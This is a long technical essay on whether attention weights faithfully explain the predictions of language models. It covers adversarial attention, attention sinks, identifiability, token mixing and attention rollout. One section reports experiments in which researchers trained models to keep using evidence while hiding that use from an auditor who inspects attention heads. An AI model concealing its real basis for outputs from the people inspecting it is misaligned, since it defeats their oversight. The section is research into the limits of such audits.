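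Even so, Wiegreffe and Pinter found adversaries on all four datasets they tested. On IMDb, one adversary's weights had an average JSD of 0.405 from the original weights, and its F1 score was 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the ordinary model. (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases the model finds; 1 is perfect.) Another IMDb adversary reached a JSD of 0.691, essentially the maximum, with an F1 of 0.888. On the diabetes task, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.690 when JSD reached 0.646. So premise 4 holds under the fairer test for film reviews, but not for diabetes at such distances.

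They also trained eight ordinary models from different random starting points to see how much attention weights vary without an adversary. On SST, a set of short sentences from film reviews, the weights changed little. On discharge summaries without a diabetes diagnosis, ordinary models could weight the same text quite differently, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those texts less remarkable.

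### Tasks that do not need learned weights

Another reply was that some of the tasks were poor tests of attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the BiLSTM with every word's weight fixed at the same value. F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. They dropped these two datasets from their later experiments, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They kept SST as a borderline case, though F1 there also fell only slightly, from 0.831 to 0.822. F1 fell more on IMDb (0.902 to 0.879), on telling chronic from acute anemia (0.938 to 0.899) and on diabetes (0.775 to 0.706).

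This narrows the scope of premise 4, since moving the weights without changing AG News predictions is little evidence about tasks that need attention. It doesn't help someone who wants to explain an AG News classifier's output. The trained model still produces a map with some words shaded more than others, and a reader can't tell from the map that these differences hardly affect the prediction.

Retraining a model with equal attention weights is also much less disruptive than putting equal weights into a finished model. When Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, put equal weights into finished BiLSTMs similar to these, F1 fell by 10.0 points on IMDb and 21.6 on anemia, several times the losses from retraining. On diabetes, every change they made to the weights reduced F1 to zero. These results support Wiegreffe and Pinter's point that the rest of a model adapts to its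 attention weights. They also show that "interchangeable" is too strong a word for the weights in some of these models.

### Testing whether the weights are informative

In their last test, which they called a diagnostic, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the weights contain useful information about words. They took the weights from a trained BiLSTM and forced a simpler model to use them. This model processed each word without any context, so the weights could help it only if they emphasized words that were informative on their own. The table gives the simpler model's F1 scores with different weights.

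| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the ordinary BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. On SST and IMDb, it did worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights, even though the adversary predicted about as accurately as the ordinary BiLSTM. The diabetes comparison is harder to interpret because that adversary's own F1 had fallen to 0.690.

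The anemia task fits Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument least well, because the adversary's weights did as well as the original ones. They attribute this to the large share of positive cases and to a few telltale words that an adversary can't easily avoid, which kept its weights closer to the original ones than on other tasks. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and the difference in distance is modest, with a JSD of about 0.58 on anemia and 0.61 to 0.65 on the other tasks. The choice of weights can also make little difference on this task, since equal weights already score 0.873.

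The diagnostic's results establish that ordinary training tends to put weight on informative words. I think this is narrower than faithfulness, because a word can be informative about the correct answer without being the word that a particular model relied on. The adversaries on SST and IMDb also show that a model can predict well while its attention map highlights words that are nearly useless by themselves. Tutek and Šnajder cautioned that copying the original model's mistakes may push the adversary towards the same patterns in the data, and that a large distance between two sets of weights doesn't show whether the new set is misleading or just another good explanation.

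### Why the weights were interchangeable

Tutek and Šnajder found a simple reason for much of the pattern. Because the attention weights sum to 1 and the final layer is linear, the score before $\sigma$ is also a weighted average of the scores that the individual states would produce alone:

$$\theta \cdot \sum_{t} a_t h_t = \sum_{t} a_t\, (\theta \cdot h_t)$$

If every state gives nearly the same score, any set of weights will give nearly the same prediction. Suppose three states have scores of −4.4, −4.6 and −4.8. The probability of a positive review is 0.011 with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and 0.009 with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. If the scores are instead −5.6, 0 and 0, so that only the first word's state contains the verdict, the same two sets of weights give probabilities of 0.011 and 0.36.

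The trained BiLSTMs often resembled the first case. On AG News, a single state gave the correct class an average probability of 0.887, and shuffling the attention weights lowered F1 by 3.9 points. On the anemia task, the average was 0.568 and shuffling lowered F1 by 22.4 points. In an example from SST, the states of most words, including neutral ones, gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence. The recurrent network had spread information about the class across the text before the attention layer assigned weights.

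This suggested, as a remedy, training each state to stay close to its own word. One of Tutek and Šnajder's methods adds a penalty for the distance between a word's embedding and its state. Another makes the network predict hidden words as a second task. With the distance penalty, shuffling the attention weights lowered F1 on IMDb by 43.3 points instead of 13.4, while the intact model's F1 fell only from 88.3 to 87.1. Adding the embedding to the state, as a transformer's residual stream does, had much less consistent effects.

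Other researchers tried to make attention a more faithful explanation. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) adds information about the task to the weights during training. *Order in the Court* lists proposals to guide attention during training or to concentrate it on fewer words. The last approach may be counterproductive. According to Bibal and colleagues, Meister and colleagues (2021) found that training for sparse attention generally made it agree less with other explanation methods.

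All these methods explain a model built for the purpose, so a user can't rely on them to decide whether to trust the attention map of a model already trained in the usual way. A large drop after shuffling also doesn't prove that the map is faithful, because it shows that the output depends on the states' weights but not which words those states represent. Tutek and Šnajder call their methods an improvement that is "by no means foolproof".

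### Models trained to hide a dependence

Pruthi and colleagues trained biography classifiers that used gender words while giving them almost no weight. The main objection to Jain and Wallace's search does not apply to these classifiers, because the model itself computed the misleading weights. Pruthi and colleagues repeated the experiment on other tasks and models, which shows how far the result extends beyond recurrent classifiers.

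In one task, researchers joined a sentence from a film review to an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia and trained BERT to classify the sentiment. They stopped the words of each sentence from attending to the other sentence, so information from the review could not move into the Wikipedia words. Only the position BERT used for its prediction could attend to both. They then penalised attention to the review, which contained all the useful evidence. Because an auditor might inspect heads one at a time, they applied the penalty to the head that gave the review the most weight. That head gave the review 96.2% of its attention on average before the penalty and less than 0.001% afterwards, while accuracy fell only from 90.8% to 90.2%. A model that never saw the review scored 50.4%.

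The smaller models were worse at this. On the same task, the BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 61.0% under the strongest penalty. On another task, Pruthi and colleagues found that training the simplest model, which attended directly to word embeddings, had made the embeddings of the penalised words much larger, so those words could still matter despite their tiny weights. They did not trace what BERT did.

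They also tested models that generate text. An English-to-German translation model normally gave 20.6% of its attention weight to the source words corresponding to the word it was producing. A mild penalty on this weight reduced it to 7.0%, and the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, fell only from 24.4 to 23.7. A stronger penalty reduced the weight to 1.1% and BLEU to 20.6, still above the 18.5 of a model with equal attention weights.

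These experiments show that a word can influence a prediction despite having a small attention weight, even in a transformer. They do not show how often ordinary training produces the same mismatch, because ordinary training does not penalize attention to particular words. Hiding a dependence convincingly also seems to take some deliberate design. Students found the manipulated maps of Pruthi and colleagues fairly convincing, but the same students gave maps from an adversary like Wiegreffe and Pinter's the lowest possible rating, 1.00 out of 4. Those maps looked wrong because the adversary had usually concentrated its weight on one uninformative word.

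### From one attention layer to a language model

Little of the early evidence came from models like today's. The survey by Bibal and colleagues lists 28 works in the debate. By my count, 22 involve a specific architecture, nine of those include a transformer, and only one studies GPT-2, a decoder-only language model. That study and a similar one on BERT found heads that follow grammatical relations, which describes a head's general behaviour rather than the reasons for one prediction.

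The requirement that weights agree with other measures (premise 1) also applies to transformer language models if the measure is the effect of removing text. The low correlation values in premise 2 do not transfer to these models, but the suspected cause, the mixing of information across tokens, is relevant to them. In the first layer, each key and value comes from a single token's embedding, as in the simple encoders where attention agreed well with gradients. In higher layers, keys and values come from states that already combine information from several tokens, as in a BiLSTM. Huang and Chan's mixed results for attention in Llama and Mistral models are consistent with a position between the two sides of the 2019 dispute.

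The kind of attention may also matter. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, ranked states by attention weight and estimated how much information the states at each rank contained about the output. The weights matched this information better with additive attention, which computes scores with a small neural network, than with the scaled dot-product attention that transformers use. Additive attention did so consistently when combined with a BiLSTM. But their models were not transformers, and Jain and Wallace had found similar results with both kinds of attention.

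Premise 3 is a claim about what counts as an explanation, so it doesn't depend on the architecture. Only someone who presents a language model's attention map as the only correct account of a prediction, rather than as partial evidence, has to defend the premise.

Premise 4, that very different weights often leave the prediction nearly unchanged, is the hardest to apply to language models. A language model produces a distribution over its whole vocabulary, so arbitrary weights are more likely to change the output noticeably than with a yes-or-no output. Wiegreffe and Pinter noted that in Jain and Wallace's own experiments, random shuffling preserved the answers much less well for questions about news articles, the task with the most open-ended output. The experiment also has a different meaning in a deep model. Jain and Wallace could alter the weights without changing any states, but in a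 transformer, new weights in one layer alter the states that later layers use, so the experimenter has to decide whether to let the later weights change as well.

Depth may nevertheless make the weights in any one layer matter less. When Tutek and Šnajder stacked more LSTM layers under the attention layer, shuffling its weights had less effect. On IMDb, shuffling lowered F1 by 13.4 points with one LSTM layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three, and the other three datasets showed the same trend. They call these results far from conclusive, and recurrent layers differ from transformer layers, but the trend weakens the case for explaining predictions from the top layer alone.

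Without attention, the last position in a decoder-only model would receive nothing from earlier ones. For these models, the reply that some tasks do not need attention might still hold in a weaker form, that they do not need the particular attention pattern the model has learned. Lopardo and colleagues describe two studies of transformers that found this. Li and colleagues (2023) used Wikipedia and synthetic text to study how transformers learn which words belong to the same topic. Even with equal attention weights, a model could come close to the lowest possible loss, because its other parts compensated. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to process nested brackets and found that one layer's attention pattern could be "nearly randomized" while accuracy stayed high. Both tasks are far simpler than ordinary language modelling, where some predictions require copying one name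 or number from earlier in the text. Equal weights would mix that name or number with everything else.

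## Why a large weight can carry little information

The 2019 experiments compared attention weights with changes in a model's output, but mostly did not examine what happens in between. In a transformer head, position $j$ adds its weighted value, converted by the output matrix, to the residual stream of the last position:

$$c_j = a_j\, v_j W_O$$

This is the value contribution of position $j$. The attention weight $a_j$ is only one factor in it.

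Suppose a model gives "Paris" a higher logit than "Rome" after the text "The capital of France is". Let $w$ be the unembedding vector of "Paris" minus that of "Rome". The dot product $c_j \cdot w$ is the amount that position $j$ directly adds to the gap between the two logits, ignoring the final normalisation and the effects on later blocks. Dividing it by the attention weight gives $u_j = v_j W_O \cdot w$, the effect per unit of weight. The table shows an invented head that attends to three positions, the first of which holds a beginning-of-text marker.

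| Position | Attention weight | Effect per unit of weight | Contribution to the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First token | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| "France" | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.600 |
| "is" | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.050 |

The head adds 0.685 to the gap in total. "France" has 20% of the attention weight and contributes about 88% of that increase, while the first token has 70% of the weight and contributes about 5%.

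### Measuring the length of a contribution

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring each contribution by its length, $\lVert a_j v_j W_O \rVert$. They tested this norm-based analysis on BERT with 992 Wikipedia passages. Before weighting, the vectors $v_j W_O$ typically varied in length by about 22% around a head's average. In the most variable head, their lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

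The difference between weight and contribution was largest for special tokens such as the separator, which marks the end of each passage in BERT's input. Separators received large weights but made small contributions, because heads that gave them more weight also tended to give them shorter vectors. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. These results support Clark and colleagues' 2019 suggestion that a BERT head attends to the separator when there is nothing useful to collect.

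Rarer words also tended to have longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length. Rarity was almost unrelated to attention weight (0.06). After excluding special tokens, full stops and commas, rarity had a correlation of 0.69 with length and 0.28 with attention weight.

Kobayashi and colleagues then tested a German-to-English translation model. They matched each English word to the German word with the largest weight or the longest contribution, and compared the matches with human alignments. For the English word that the decoder had just read, the error rate in the best layer was 29.8% using weights and 25.0% using lengths. For the word it was about to produce, the best layers had error rates of 47.7% and 41.4%. In the early layers, the largest weights tended to fall on the German source of the word just read rather than the next one, so even an accurate alignment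 can mislead someone who wants to explain the next word.

A contribution's length doesn't measure its direction. If $w$ has length 1, a contribution of length 2 that is almost perpendicular to it might add only 0.1 to the gap, while a contribution of length 1 that points nearly the same way adds 0.9. Long contributions can also cancel each other. And a contribution has the same length whether we compare "Paris" with "Rome" or with "the", although different input words may have decided the two comparisons. A short contribution can't directly change any logit much, so length is more useful for ruling positions out than for identifying the ones that mattered.

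### Attention sinks

In decoder-only models, the first position usually gets the largest weight. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, discovered how much models depend on it when they tried to run them on very long texts using less memory. When they kept the keys and values of only the latest 1,024 tokens, the perplexity of Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens was 5,158. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text; choosing at random among 100 equally likely tokens gives a perplexity of 100.) When they kept the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered rather than their meaning.

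Xiao and colleagues called these positions attention sinks. Their explanation is that the softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first token is a convenient place because every later position can attend to it. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) notes that sinks also occur in BERT and in image models, which have no causal mask. The mask therefore helps explain why the sink is usually at the first position in a decoder, but not why sinks exist.

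The mask also prevents the first position from attending to any other position, so its state depends only on the first token. If every prompt starts with the same marker, each head always gets the same value vector from that position, and that vector can't contain any information about France.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that the first token's value vector in Llama-3-8B is also much shorter than those of other tokens. Its keys are short too, but they point in a similar direction to most queries, so they still produce high scores. The first token received an average attention weight above 0.3 in 99% of heads, and in 91% of heads when the input was a random sequence of tokens.

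Their most direct test used small models with about 60 million parameters, not counting embeddings. They gave each head an extra learned key and fixed its value at zero. The extra entry became a sink in 73% of heads, and the first token was no longer a sink in any of them. The loss barely changed (3.72 with the extra entry and 3.73 without it). Most heads therefore put a large share of their weight on an entry that adds nothing to the output. The learned term that OpenAI adds to the softmax in gpt-oss works similarly, since it takes a share of the total weight without contributing a vector.

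### What the weight on a sink does

A sink can affect the prediction even if it contributes almost nothing itself, because its weight leaves less for other positions. If we stop the invented head from attending to the first token, the weights of "France" and "is" rise to 0.67 and 0.33, and the head's effect on the gap rises from 0.685 to about 2.17. The first token added very little itself, but its weight reduced the other contributions to 30% of what they would otherwise have been.

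Deleting the first token from each attention map and rescaling the remaining weights can therefore be misleading. Suppose one head gives 0.98 of its weight to the first token, 0.015 to word X and 0.005 to word Y, while another gives them 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70. If we delete the first token, rescale each head's weights and then average across the heads, X and Y get nearly equal scores of 0.49 and 0.51, even though the first head was almost inactive. Averaging the original weights gives 0.11 for X and 0.35 for Y, which at least preserves the difference in activity between the heads.

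Researchers disagree about why training produces sinks. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks prevent too much mixing. Each attention layer averages information across tokens, and over many layers this could make the tokens' states too similar to be useful. They gave Gemma 7B a prompt, changed one word, for example "greatest" to "best", and measured how much the states of other tokens changed. Those states changed much more when they removed the marker at the start of the text. This is good evidence that Gemma relies on its sink to limit mixing, though a model trained without one might limit mixing in some other way.

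One reported example is a head in Gemma's first layer that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise puts its weight on the beginning marker. The marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest, so the head changes the state very little unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

If sinks limit mixing, larger models and models trained on longer texts should need them more. Barbero and colleagues report that both predictions held, in the Llama 3.1 family and in models they trained themselves. They found that about 80% of heads in the largest Llama 3.1 model formed strong sinks. But the evidence on size is mixed. Gu and colleagues compared several model families and found more pronounced sinks in larger models only in the Pythia family.

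*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) gives a related account, in which sinks let a model control the scale of everything else that passes through a normalisation step, as the first token does in the invented head. This is compatible with the mixing account, because shrinking the other contributions also slows mixing.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces sinks to a few early feed-forward blocks that give certain tokens extremely large activations. Normalisation then turns the states of these tokens into nearly identical vectors, so their keys barely change from one prompt to another. Heads whose queries align with those keys develop sinks.

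Some researchers doubt that sinks are inert. *BOS Summary* (2026), which covers models that process both images and text, cites an analysis in which sinks encode global information that shapes the output. In a causal model, the first position can't encode information about later tokens because it can't attend to them. The claim is more plausible for sinks that form on image patches later in the input. A sink's contribution therefore has to be measured, and can't be dismissed just because its weight is large and its position looks uninformative.

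### Models without sinks

If a head uses the sink to do nothing, giving it another way to do nothing should make the sink disappear. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on 15-billion-parameter language models in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. They added a gate that multiplies each component of a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the state of the attending position. The average weight on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and perplexity improved from 6.026 to 5.761. The attention weights still summed to 1, so that requirement alone does not force a model to form sinks.

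Variants of the gate show which features mattered.

| Version | Weight on the first token | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No gate | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Gate on each head's output | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| Same gate, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Gate on the values | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Output gate that ignores the input | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Output gate that cannot go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

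The sink nearly disappeared only when each head could reduce its own output for a particular query. A gate on the values can't do this as well because it is set at the source position, which has no access to later queries. The value gate also provides evidence against a close link between sinks and large activations, since it reduced the average maximum activation from 1,053 to 125 but left almost 30% of the attention weight on the first token.

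Gu and colleagues removed sinks differently, by replacing the softmax with a sigmoid function, whose outputs need not sum to 1. In models with one billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to about 2%, and the loss was slightly higher (3.10 instead of 3.07). So models can work well without sinks, at least at these sizes.

Sinks may even hurt performance when engineers extend a model to longer texts than it was trained on. Qiu and colleagues tested gated and ordinary versions of their 1.7-billion-parameter model on long-context skills. The two versions scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens, before the extension. After Qiu and colleagues extended them to 128,000 tokens, the gated version scored 58.8 and the ordinary version 31.7. They suspect that the sink pattern adapts poorly to the change in position encoding, but say they have no rigorous explanation.

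Removing the sink makes an attention map look more sensible, but the map still doesn't show how much each token contributes to the output. The average gate value in the best version was 0.116, so the gates usually suppress most of a head's output. A head could put 0.90 of its weight on "France" and still contribute almost nothing because its gate is nearly closed. In an ordinary model, a large weight on the first token would have shown that the head was nearly inactive.

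### Different weights with exactly the same output

Different attention weights can also produce the same head output. Researchers had to search for the adversarial weights that left a recurrent classifier's prediction nearly unchanged. But Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that on long texts, infinitely many alternative sets of weights leave a transformer head's output exactly unchanged.

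Suppose a head's values at three positions are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3, and its weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The weighted sum is 2. Weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 also give 2, and so do weights that put everything on the middle position (0, 1, 0) or nothing on it (0.5, 0, 0.5).

In general, let $T$ be the matrix whose rows are the vectors $v_j W_O$ for $n$ positions, and let $a$ be the row of weights. The head's output is $aT$. A change $\delta$ to the weights leaves this output the same, and keeps the sum of the weights at 1, if

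$$\delta T = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{n} \delta_j = 0$$

Each value has $d_v$ components, so $T$ has rank at most $d_v$, however wide the residual stream is. The first condition therefore imposes at most $d_v$ independent constraints on the $n$ entries of $\delta$, and the second adds one more. At least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions remain. With 1,000 positions and 128-dimensional values, there are at least

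$$1{,}000 - 128 - 1 = 871$$

The new weights also have to be non-negative. Since a softmax gives every visible position a weight above zero, a small enough step in any of these directions is always possible. The step may have to be tiny if nearly all the weight is on one position, because the other weights can fall only slightly before they reach zero. Short attention windows also limit the result, because a head that sees only 128 positions and has 128-dimensional values is not guaranteed to have any such direction.

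Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. They call the rest effective attention:

$$a^{\text{eff}} = a - \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathrm{LN}(T)}(a)$$

Here $\mathrm{LN}(T)$, the left null space of $T$, is the set of vectors $\delta$ with $\delta T = 0$, and Proj is the projection onto it. In BERT, whose values have 64 dimensions, effective attention was identical to ordinary attention for texts under 64 tokens and diverged from it as texts grew longer. Effective attention also lacked the peak on separator tokens that ordinary attention had in the middle layers, which agrees with the norm-based results.

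But effective attention is hard to interpret as a corrected attention map. In the example with values 1, 2 and 3, it is about 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43 for every set of weights that produces an output of 2. The third position gets the largest score even if the head gave it no weight. Effective attention can also be negative and need not sum to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* defines an alternative called "efficient attention" that remains a probability distribution.

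*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) raises a different objection, that alternative weights count only if the head could compute them from its queries and keys. The 871 directions are free changes to a list of weights, but a model can't choose 1,000 weights independently. If the keys stay fixed, the last position can change its weights only through its query. A 128-dimensional query has 128 numbers to adjust, and keeping the output fixed generally imposes 128 conditions, so there is usually no continuous range of queries that gives the same output. Different key matrices could produce other weights, but the model would have to use those matrices on every other text too.

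I think this objection defeats the claim that a trained model could just as easily have attended in any of these ways. But a given weight may still be larger or smaller without changing the output, depending on how the other weights change with it. A weight of 0.60 on a word therefore does not by itself show that the model had to attend to the word that much to produce its output.

### Attention, gradients and LIME in one layer

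In a deep network, attention could disagree with other explanation methods for many reasons. Lopardo and colleagues analysed a one-layer classifier, where many of these reasons don't apply because it has no residual stream or feed-forward network. Its query comes from a special classification token, which has the same role as the last position in a language model.

Their gradient formula applies to the invented head if we treat $x_j$ as the embedding of a single token and hold the query fixed. Let $g$ be the head's total effect on the gap between "Paris" and "Rome", which is 0.685. With $q$ and $w$ written as column vectors, the gradient of $g$ with respect to token $j$ is

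$$\nabla_{x_j} g = a_j\Big[\,W_V W_O\, w + \frac{u_j - g}{\sqrt{d_k}}\, W_K\, q\,\Big]$$

Changing a token's embedding changes its value, which the first term measures. It also changes the token's key, and so how much weight the token takes from the others, which the second term measures. The second term is negative for the first token's score because that token's effect per unit of weight (0.05) is below the head's average (0.685). More weight on the first token would reduce the gap, even though the token's own contribution is positive.

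A common way to turn the gradient into one score per token is to take its dot product with the embedding. For this head, the result is

$$x_j \cdot \nabla_{x_j} g = a_j u_j + a_j (u_j - g)\, s_j$$

The first term is the value contribution to the gap, and $s_j$ is the attention score before the softmax. The weights in the example correspond to scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0, which give the following results. The last column shows the result when we prevent the head from attending to a position and recompute the other weights.

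| Position | Attention weight | Value contribution to the gap | Gradient times input | Change in gap when masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First token | 0.70 | 0.035 | −0.83 | +1.48 |
| "France" | 0.20 | 0.600 | 0.92 | −0.58 |
| "is" | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.05 | +0.02 |

Only the attention weight ranks the first token as the main support for "Paris". The other measures all identify "France" as the main support. Their results for the first token differ because the value contribution measures what a position supplied in the actual run, while masking also counts the weight it took from other positions. Gradient times input has the further weakness that adding 1 to every score would change the first token's result from −0.83 to −1.28, even though the weights and the output would stay the same.

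LIME's perturbations here replace random sets of words with an unknown-word token. For long documents without repeated words, Lopardo and colleagues show that its score for a word in a one-head model is approximately

$$\beta_j \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\,\big(a_j u_j - a_j' u_j'\big)$$

Here $u_j$ is the word's effect on the classifier's score per unit of weight, and $a_j'$ and $u_j'$ are the weight and effect of the unknown-word token that replaces it. LIME compares the word's value contribution with that of its replacement, so the explanation depends on the choice of replacement. LIME can give a heavily weighted word a score near zero if the word's value has no effect on the output, or if the replacement contributes about as much.

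In this model, the attention weight multiplies the whole gradient. This helps explain why Jain and Wallace found that attention and gradients agreed more when their encoder processed each word separately. Lopardo and colleagues caution that the relationship may not hold in deeper models, where approximation errors can also build up from layer to layer.

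## Why a position does not stand for its word

In a model with more than one layer, the attention weight on a position may not be a weight on the word printed there. Suppose a text contains "not good", and layer 1 adds information from "not" to the position of "good". If a head in layer 2 then gives that position a weight of 0.8, it may be collecting something closer to "not good", but a heat map would shade only "good".

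Anyone who reads an attention heat map above the first layer as showing attention to words assumes that the state at each position still represents the word printed there. In a decoder, this is strictly true only at the first position, which has no earlier positions to take information from. This problem is separate from the finding that different weights can give a head the same output, because even unique weights would apply to states that mix information from several words.

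### What a deeper state retains

Brunner and colleagues tested how much of the original word survives in BERT, using 408 examples with an average of 58 tokens. They took the state at each position and looked for the most similar input embedding in the same text. This usually found the right word up to layer 4, but accuracy fell steadily after that. After training a linear map to convert states back into embeddings, they recovered 93% of tokens even from the last layer. Choosing among about 58 candidates is easier than identifying the word from BERT's whole vocabulary.

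They also measured how strongly each state depends on each input word. For the state $e_j$ at position $j$ and the input embedding $x_i$, the contribution of word $i$ is

$$c_{i,j} = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

This is the share of the state's sensitivity to small input changes that belongs to word $i$.

| Depth in BERT | Median contribution of the position's own word | Positions where another word contributes more |
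| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| Layer 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| Layer 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

The two results are compatible. In a text of 58 tokens, an equal share of the state's sensitivity would be 1.7% per token, so a word with a 10.7% share can still stand out enough for a trained map to identify it. But a head that attends to this position receives a value computed from the whole state, and almost nine-tenths of that state's sensitivity is to other words.

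Most of the information a position absorbs comes from nearby words. Brunner and colleagues found that the closest neighbours contributed most at every depth, although distant words contributed more in later layers than in earlier ones. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) also finds that GPT-2's early attention favours nearby tokens. So even when the shaded word is not the one that matters, it often roughly indicates the right phrase.

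The 93% figure may not hold for decoder-only models. BERT learned to fill in hidden words, so its top layer has to represent the word at each position, whereas a decoder's top layer has to represent the next one. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained the same architecture on the same text with both objectives. They estimated how much information the states of frequent words contained about the input token. In the model trained to fill in words, this information fell and then recovered in the top two layers. In the left-to-right model it kept falling, while information about the next token grew.

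A word can still be recoverable from a state after the measured information about it has fallen. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost surely give a decoder different states. Its method recovers a prompt from left to right, trying candidates for each next token until one, combined with the tokens already found, reproduces the observed state. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used gradient-based search to reconstruct 10-token prompts from GPT-2's last-layer states. They recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly, and 97.5% when they considered more candidates. These results rule out the claim that deep states lose their words, but a heat map still doesn't show which words a head used, because a state contains traces of every earlier word.

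### A direct test of the premise

In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) set out to study how models represent abstraction, for example through attention between "Labradoodle" and "dog". They followed the usual procedure on short sentences, pairs of sentences with small grammatical differences, and simple prompts about relations. They extracted the attention weights of every head, drew heat maps and arc diagrams, and treated the largest weights as possible relations between words. Then they tested whether the procedure's assumptions held.

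They first measured the cosine similarity between each token's state and its original embedding. The similarity had "dropped substantially" by the middle layers, and they concluded that the states no longer corresponded cleanly to individual tokens. They then shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the attention scores or swapped positions. The resulting maps still appeared linguistically structured.

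The first test can't distinguish a word that has disappeared from one that the model now stores in a different form. Brunner and colleagues found that direct comparison with the embeddings failed in deep layers where a trained linear map still succeeded. The second test is more damaging to common practice. If an attention map still looks sensible after someone shuffles the words, looking sensible is poor evidence that it describes relations between them.

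How far either result generalises is unclear. Abdelhalim and colleagues give no figures for the attention tests and don't explain how they judged that a map looked structured. The only model they name for this part of the work is BERT, in an illustration. Their claim that mixing undermines word-level readings agrees with the measurements in BERT, but they don't show how severe the problem is in current decoders.

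### Tracing attention back to the input

If each position absorbs others, one remedy is to follow the attention weights down through the layers to the original tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of doing this. Both start by averaging the heads in each layer to get one matrix $A^{(l)}$, whose rows show how each position distributes its attention. To represent the residual stream, they give half of every row to the position itself:

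$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I$$

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the top layer to the bottom:

$$R = \hat{A}^{(L)}\hat{A}^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat{A}^{(1)}$$

The row of $R$ for the last position gives a score to each input token, and the scores sum to 1.

Take three positions, a, b and c, and two layers. In layer 1, b gives 0.9 of its attention to a and 0.1 to itself, while a and c attend only to themselves. In layer 2, c gives 0.8 to b and 0.2 to itself. After the residual adjustment, b's row in layer 1 is 0.45 on a and 0.55 on b, and c's row in layer 2 is 0.40 on b and 0.60 on c. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) describes the matrix product as a sum over paths, which makes the result easy to check:

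- from c through b to a: 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18
- from c through b to b: 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22
- from c through c to c: 0.60 × 1 = 0.60

The layer 2 map gives a no weight at all, yet a receives a rollout score of 0.18 because b had absorbed it.

Attention flow treats the same adjusted weights as pipe capacities and calculates the most that could pass between c and each input token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the flow to a is 0.40, the smaller of 0.40 and 0.45.

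| Method | a | b | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 2 attention | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Rollout | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Flow | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The flow scores sum to more than 1 because the method calculates each token's maximum separately, so the same 0.40 pipe can count toward both a and b. Flow is therefore better at finding a group of possible sources than at ranking them. The computation it requires also grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so a text ten times as long takes about 10,000 times as much.

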